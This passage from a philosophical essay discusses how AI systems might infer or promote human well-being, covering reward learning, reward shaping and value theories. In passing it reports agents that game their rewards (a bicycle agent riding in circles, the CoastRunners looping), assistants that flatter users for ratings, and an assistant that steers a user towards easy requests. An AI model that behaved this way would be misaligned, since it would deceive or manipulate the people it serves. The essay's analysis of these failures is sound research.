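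Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a stranger possibility from a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann, that a person might always choose whatever satisfies her preferences *least*. On this hypothesis, the runner would rather stay on the sofa, and she runs because running is what she wants least. This fits her behaviour exactly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule out such hypotheses just by preferring simpler explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a choice someone has thought about for longer is better evidence of what she values. This seems a good way to rule out that hypothesis about the runner, but it doesn't help us decide whether she runs for fitness or enjoyment, because she is choosing sensibly on both explanations.

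### Giving credit for a means

A machine learns slowly if it gets a reward only at the end of a task, so engineers often add rewards for progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, describes how this can go wrong. Two researchers were training a machine to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Slides from Brown University (2024) similarly warn that if a robot footballer gets a reward for reaching the ball as well as for scoring, the rewards for reaching the ball may add up to more than the reward for a goal.

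In Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle problem, every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and γ is 1. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward scores 2 and a step back scores −1. A bicycle that keeps going forward and back gains 1 point per round trip, and its total will eventually exceed any score it could get by finishing. The engineers meant the bonus to encourage the machine towards the goal, but bonus points count towards the total like any other points.

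Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to take the credit back. We give each state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add this to the reward for every step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If a step forward raises the potential by 3, it earns 3 extra points, and the step back loses an extra 3. Going forward and back still loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

To see why this never changes which policy is best, we can add up the extra rewards over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

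[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third takes that away. After *T* steps, everything in the middle has cancelled, leaving

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are finite, the first of these terms approaches zero as *T* grows. (If γ is 1, we set the potential of the final state to zero.) So the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the machine does. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's total reward can't change which policy is best. Klassen points out that nearly best policies also stay nearly best, which is useful because machines often don't find the best one.

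When we counted every desire, Ana scored 24 and Ben scored 10 for the same enjoyment, because Ana, who wanted enjoyment for its own sake, also wanted health and a gym membership, though only as steps towards it. Treating those means as potentials removes the difference. Suppose the starting state has a potential of 0, having the membership 6, being healthy 8, and the final state 0. With γ at 1, Ana gets 6 for joining the gym, 2 more for becoming healthy and 10 for the enjoyment, then loses 8 at the end. Her total is 6 + 2 + 10 − 8 = 10, the same as Ben's. If the enjoyment never arrives, her total is 6 + 2 − 8 = 0.

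But the potentials cancel whatever their values are. If we gave wearing red socks a potential of 1,000, the best policy would stay the same, so something can have a high potential without really being a means to anything. The helpful potentials are the accurate ones. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if each state's potential is the highest total reward the machine can get from that state. Being healthy then earns credit equal to the reward it will lead to, which seems a fair description of valuing health only as a means and being right about how useful it is.

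The machine that watches the runner can't determine whether she gives herself credit for getting fit and later takes it back. The same policies are best for her either way, even after someone invents the pill, so this doesn't matter, but whether she wants fitness or enjoyment does.

### What more evidence can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses how much we could learn about a reward function from various kinds of evidence, given an unlimited amount of each. A kind of evidence can't distinguish two reward functions that would produce the same evidence. Whether this is a problem depends on what we want to use the reward function for. If every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same policy, we can pick any of them.

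A person who always does what is best for her reveals only which actions are best. If she makes mistakes in the way the exp(β × value) model describes, she reveals more, because she makes worse mistakes less often. Even so, her behaviour doesn't reveal potentials, and it may not reveal how she values the different results that one action can have.

Suppose an exercise class leaves the runner energetic half the time and sore half the time. One reward function gives 4 if she comes home energetic and 0 if sore. Another gives 2 either way. Both make the class worth 2 on average, so both predict that she will usually skip it for a film worth 3. Then a better teacher takes over, and everyone comes home energetic. She should now go to the class under the first reward function, which makes it worth 4, but still see the film under the second.

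Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evidence reveals only such averages, and the chances of an action's results then change, a reward function that fits all the old evidence could give that action any average value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, which seems right for exercise classes. So a machine could predict her choices perfectly in one town and have no basis for deciding what to do for her in another.

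We would do better to ask her to compare particular stretches of behaviour, such as a class that leaves her energetic and a class that leaves her sore. Such comparisons can even reveal potentials. Potentials cancel over a complete course of events, but if a stretch ends when she becomes fit, the credit for becoming fit hasn't yet cancelled and will affect her answer. Her occasional mistakes also help. If she always picks the better stretch, we learn only her ranking, but if she picks the worse one 40% of the time, we learn that the two are close in value.

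Skalse and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, we could find out the reward for everything that can happen, but we would learn nothing about things that can't happen. If nobody has invented the pill, the runner can compare every possible run with every possible evening on the sofa, and we still couldn't tell from her answers whether she values fitness or enjoyment. We could ask her to imagine the pill, but as we have seen, people often change the story when asked to imagine an experience machine.

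The other approach is to observe her in different environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of evidence reduces the ambiguity when each reveals something the other doesn't. But most of the kinds they consider leave similar questions unresolved as long as the environment stays the same. If the joyless drill were the only exercise available for a week, the machine would learn more about the runner than it would from watching her ordinary mornings for another forty years. Frank learned about Suzie in the same way, after her father's tickets arrived.

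All this supposes that people behave as the model describes. Skalse and colleagues admit that real people rarely do, and real evidence is limited.

### Machines that aim at good feelings

Engineers could instead decide what a machine should aim at. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses what hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories would each imply for AI assistants. It uses that term for systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone who talks to them in ordinary language. For a hedonist, the natural aim is to make users feel good.

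Gabriel and colleagues point out that no instrument measures pleasure directly, so developers have to rely on something they expect to go with it, such as what people report. A machine can then improve the report without improving the feeling. Gabriel describes a similar failure in the computer game CoastRunners, where researchers trained an artificial player to get a high score and it went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. In the same way, an assistant rewarded for high ratings may learn to flatter. It might tell a man that his novel is brilliant and get ten out of ten from him, even though publishers go on to reject the novel for two years. Gabriel and colleagues include sycophancy among the behaviours that we may mistake for real help.

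A hedonist can blame this on the rating, since the man lost far more pleasure in his two miserable years than the flattery gave him. But even a perfect measure of feeling wouldn't remove every problem. Gabriel and colleagues mention the U-index, which measures the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. A machine could bring a woman's U-index down to zero by keeping her lightly sedated all day. The hedonist will say that the machine should also count pleasure, and that sedation provides very little. But the machine could then give her the pill instead, and she might enjoy it more than running, seeing her friends and singing in the choir put together.

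Most people would be horrified by such a machine. If P is better off than Q, as most of us think, then the machine makes the woman's life worse for her in an important respect. But a hedonist can be horrified too, because hedonism is a theory about what is good for her and doesn't imply that a machine may put something in her coffee without asking. To learn anything about well-being from this example, we would have to suppose that she had freely agreed, and then much of the horror would go away.

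### Machines that do what people choose

Perhaps the machine should do what people want, but Gabriel distinguishes several things this could mean. A machine that follows *instructions* to the letter will treat people as the gods treated King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. One that follows *intentions* will act on what Midas meant, but he may have meant something foolish. The machine could also be designed to satisfy the preferences people reveal in their behaviour, or those they would have if they were rational and well informed.

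Most of these methods have difficulty when a person wants something only as a means to something else. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to make sure she walks 10,000 steps a day, because walking helps her sleep. The assistant is rewarded for her steps and becomes very good at getting her to walk. In the spring she moves to night shifts, and the walks start keeping her awake. If the assistant is still rewarded for steps, it will keep getting her to walk. She did want to walk, but only because it helped her sleep, and it no longer does. The assistant may not learn this from her behaviour for some time, either, since people can keep up a habit for months after it stops serving its purpose.

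The problem arises because the machine counts steps as an end when they are a means to sleep. If it treated the steps as a potential and got its real reward for sleep, it would take back any credit it had given for the walks. With enough experience of the night shifts, it would learn to leave her alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the closely related criticism that a preference only ranks two options and doesn't include the reason for the ranking. Without the reason, we are unlikely to predict the person's preferences between new options in a way that person would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that researchers use "reward" both for what is desirable in itself and for what is only useful for getting it.

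They propose that machines should model a person's decision in three stages. She first evaluates the options by several standards, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and finally decides what to do. On this model, the machine could record that the woman approves of walking as good for her sleep. The model is an improvement, but it doesn't by itself separate ends from means. Two people may both judge options by their effect on health, one because she wants to be healthy for its own sake and the other because she hates being ill. The machine would still have to find out which standards matter to a person only because of others.

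Gabriel raises more familiar problems for revealed preferences. People choose things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences, some malicious, about how other people should behave. And people who have had few opportunities may adapt by wanting very little, so a machine that gives them what they want may leave them badly off.

If low expectations are easy to satisfy, a machine rewarded for satisfying people can earn more by lowering their expectations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the general problem: if an assistant pursues whatever its user asks for, but adds up its rewards over all her requests, it will score higher when she makes easier ones. Suppose it earns 10 points for ordering her a takeaway and only 4 for teaching her an hour of Greek. It can then raise its score by talking her out of learning Greek. The woman with heart failure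 may be wise to stop caring about hill walking, but we would object to a machine that kept pressing her until she stopped.

One proposed solution is to build assistants that have no preference between one series of requests and another. Such an assistant would try to teach Greek well when asked, but would not steer its user towards or away from it. It is still unclear how to build this at scale.

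Lyngs and colleagues imagine executives discussing what to measure at Gamaface, a firm whose software advises three billion people on what to do next. Randy wants to measure how much people use what the company offers, and to check for addiction by asking them now and then whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. Harald thinks people often regret what they wanted at the time, so he would have users look back over their activities and rate how well each one fits the person they would like to be. Nichola replies that someone may regret the life she chose even though she would have regretted the alternative more, or may regret nothing because she doesn't know what she missed. Shogenji's idler, who prefers her life because she has come to hate discipline, would score very well on Harald's measure.

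A machine that served informed preferences would correct some mistakes. The woman on night shifts would no longer want to walk if she knew what it was doing to her sleep. But Gabriel notes that someone can be fully informed and instrumentally rational and still have self-destructive or worthless aims, so the machine would also help the grass-counter count grass. And if a user wanted only her own experiences for their own sake, the collapse argument would apply to her, and a machine that served her final desires would offer her the pill. She might welcome it, though the responses of Nozick's readers and Weijers's students suggest that few people are like her.

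### Machines that work from a list

Gabriel next suggests that machines should promote a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for her. His examples include physical health, security, nutrition, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks that people who disagree about well-being still mostly accept some core elements. A machine with this aim wouldn't help users harm themselves. He thinks that avoiding damage to people's interests should be a rough limit on what AI may do, alongside safety requirements.

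A limit of this kind is much easier to defend than a machine that maximises everything on the list. A machine rewarded for health would aim to get the man's leaky valve repaired, as long as the operation didn't take too much away from anything else on the list. He would spend a fortnight recovering from surgery on a valve he had never noticed and never would have. Silvio would lose his week's holiday to be rid of tumours that were never going to affect him. In both cases the machine's score would go up, but it is very hard to see what the man would gain.

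(In practice we should usually treat leaky valves and tumours, because we can't know in advance that they will stay harmless. A machine that valued health only as a means would recommend treatment for the same reason, and would change its advice if it somehow learned that they were harmless.)

The same thing can happen with goods with a stronger claim to be on the list. Suppose a solitary man is happy with his garden and his radio, and an assistant keeps arranging for people to visit him. He is polite to them and relieved when they go. Reichlin would say that the man may come to appreciate friendship once he has tried it, and perhaps he will. But if he never does, we can say the assistant is doing him good only if we reject the idea that a benefit has to engage us.

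A list theorist can reply that autonomy is on the list too, so a machine that forces friends on people fails by its own standard. This is right, so a sensible list wouldn't lead to the worst kinds of bullying. The reply doesn't help, though, if the solitary man accepts the visits because he can't be bothered to object. He has chosen to put up with them, and the machine has added to his social life, but he still gets nothing out of them.

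Developers also have to decide what goes on the list and how to measure it. At Gamaface, Nichola wants the software to guide people towards what experts say makes lives go well. Randy asks whether it should nudge everyone to get married if psychologists find that married people are happier on average. An average doesn't show whether marriage would suit a particular user. Gabriel and colleagues also warn that a correlation may disappear when somebody acts on it, unless one thing causes the other.

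They also report a study of health as a stand-in for well-being towards the end of life, when we might expect health to matter most. People's current illnesses accounted for only 20% of the variation in how well they said they were doing, a correlation of about 0.45. This doesn't refute a theorist who includes health in her list of what is good for people, because she can say that their reports leave out part of what is good for them. But we shouldn't assume that a machine that looks after its users' health is thereby looking after most of their well-being.

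Objective lists do have one practical advantage, because flattery has little effect on how well someone scores on them. An assistant's praise can raise a man's opinion of his novel in a minute, but it can't give him a close friend or lower his cholesterol. Gabriel and colleagues think a machine based on desire satisfaction is more easily led towards spurious goals than one based on an objective list. But the advantage depends on how developers measure the items on the list. If they measure friendship by counting messages, the machine can raise the score by getting people to send more messages, without making them closer friends.

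### Whether combining the theories settles conflicts

Each of these aims goes wrong when a machine pursues it alone, so combining them is natural. Gabriel favours basing AI on moral principles, partly because these can let people direct the machine within objective limits. Since people reasonably disagree about values, he wants a fair way of choosing principles that people with different values can endorse, rather than leaving engineers to find the true moral theory and install it.

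In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go further toward promoting well-being. They come from several universities and from AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most alignment research has tried to prevent harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can satisfy a long list of safety rules while still flattering or distracting its users. They want systems that remain safe but also actively support human and ecological flourishing, which they take to include physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships.

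They suggest that aiming at people's good might prevent failures such as flattery without the need to correct them one by one. That is possible, and they cite some evidence for the parallel claim in psychology, where methods from positive psychology have been found to reduce psychiatric symptoms. But an assistant that aims at people's good can also fail in ways that one that only avoids harm can't. For example, it might fill the solitary man's house with visitors.

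A broad conception of flourishing includes something from every theory of well-being, so it gives clear guidance whenever the theories agree. If an assistant helps a woman find a choir that she had been wanting to join and that she loves, every theory counts this as good for her. When the theories disagree, a broad conception needs some way to compare the different goods. Suppose an assistant is suggesting how a man might spend an evening. It scores two options out of ten for how much he would enjoy them, how much he wants them and how much they contribute to the goods on the list theorist's list. Another four episodes of a series score 8, 9 and 1, and choir practice scores 6, 4 and 7. If we add the scores, the series wins by 18 to 17. If we count the list score twice, choir practice wins by 24 to 19. The hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist disagree about how much each score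 should count, and including all three scores doesn't settle which of them is right.

Multiplying the scores, as we did with fitness and enjoyment, gives 8 × 9 × 1 = 72 for the series and 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 for the choir. This ranking seems sensible, but multiplying can also give odd results. If a dying man loves a piece of music that does nothing for any good on the list, hearing it scores zero, as it would on the strictest hybrid theories. A less drastic rule would reject any option that does very badly in one column and let the user choose among the rest. This would exclude both the pill and the joyless drill, but it might also exclude an evening of television.

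Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to expect a single ranking at all. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, people will usually trade price against quality, or time against comfort, so a single score may work well enough. But sometimes two options are good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. If a machine scores them on one scale, the resulting ranking will be arbitrary. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer several plans that weigh these goods differently, and let the user pick. This seems right for large decisions, such as whether to change career. It is less practical for the hundreds of small decisions an assistant might make in a week, and the user's choice may still reflect what appeals to him at that moment.

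Laukkonen and colleagues also think users and communities should decide what a system aims at. They warn that a system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push users towards a narrow set of values and justify this as kindness. A user may ask for a system that just does what she says, or she may authorise one to help her live up to her longer-term goals. They call the second arrangement consented guidance and contrast it with a system that sets such goals for her.

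This is a good answer to the question of who should decide. It doesn't include an account of what is good for the person who decides, and it doesn't need one. A hedonist and a list theorist can agree to let the solitary man send his visitors away, even if they disagree about whether he is better off without them. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than try to maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences. A good librarian finds a reader the book she asks for, and perhaps mentions a better one, without first working out whether reading it will improve her life.

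However, a person's wishes can conflict. Gabriel and colleagues say that one of the most important open questions in designing assistants is how to balance users' short-term wishes against their long-term well-being. Suppose that in September the runner tells her assistant to get her out of bed four mornings a week and to ignore her if she complains, but one wet morning in November she tells it to be quiet. Always following the first instruction would hold her to a decision she made before she knew what November would be like, but letting her override it every time would make it pointless.

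Knowing why she wanted to run would help the assistant. If she runs only to feel well, and she has slept badly and has a sore throat, then leaving her in bed serves the purpose she had in September. If she wants to finish a marathon in the spring whether or not she enjoys the training, a bad night is a much weaker reason to let her skip the run. She may never have asked herself which is true, in which case the assistant could let her sleep and ask her at breakfast.
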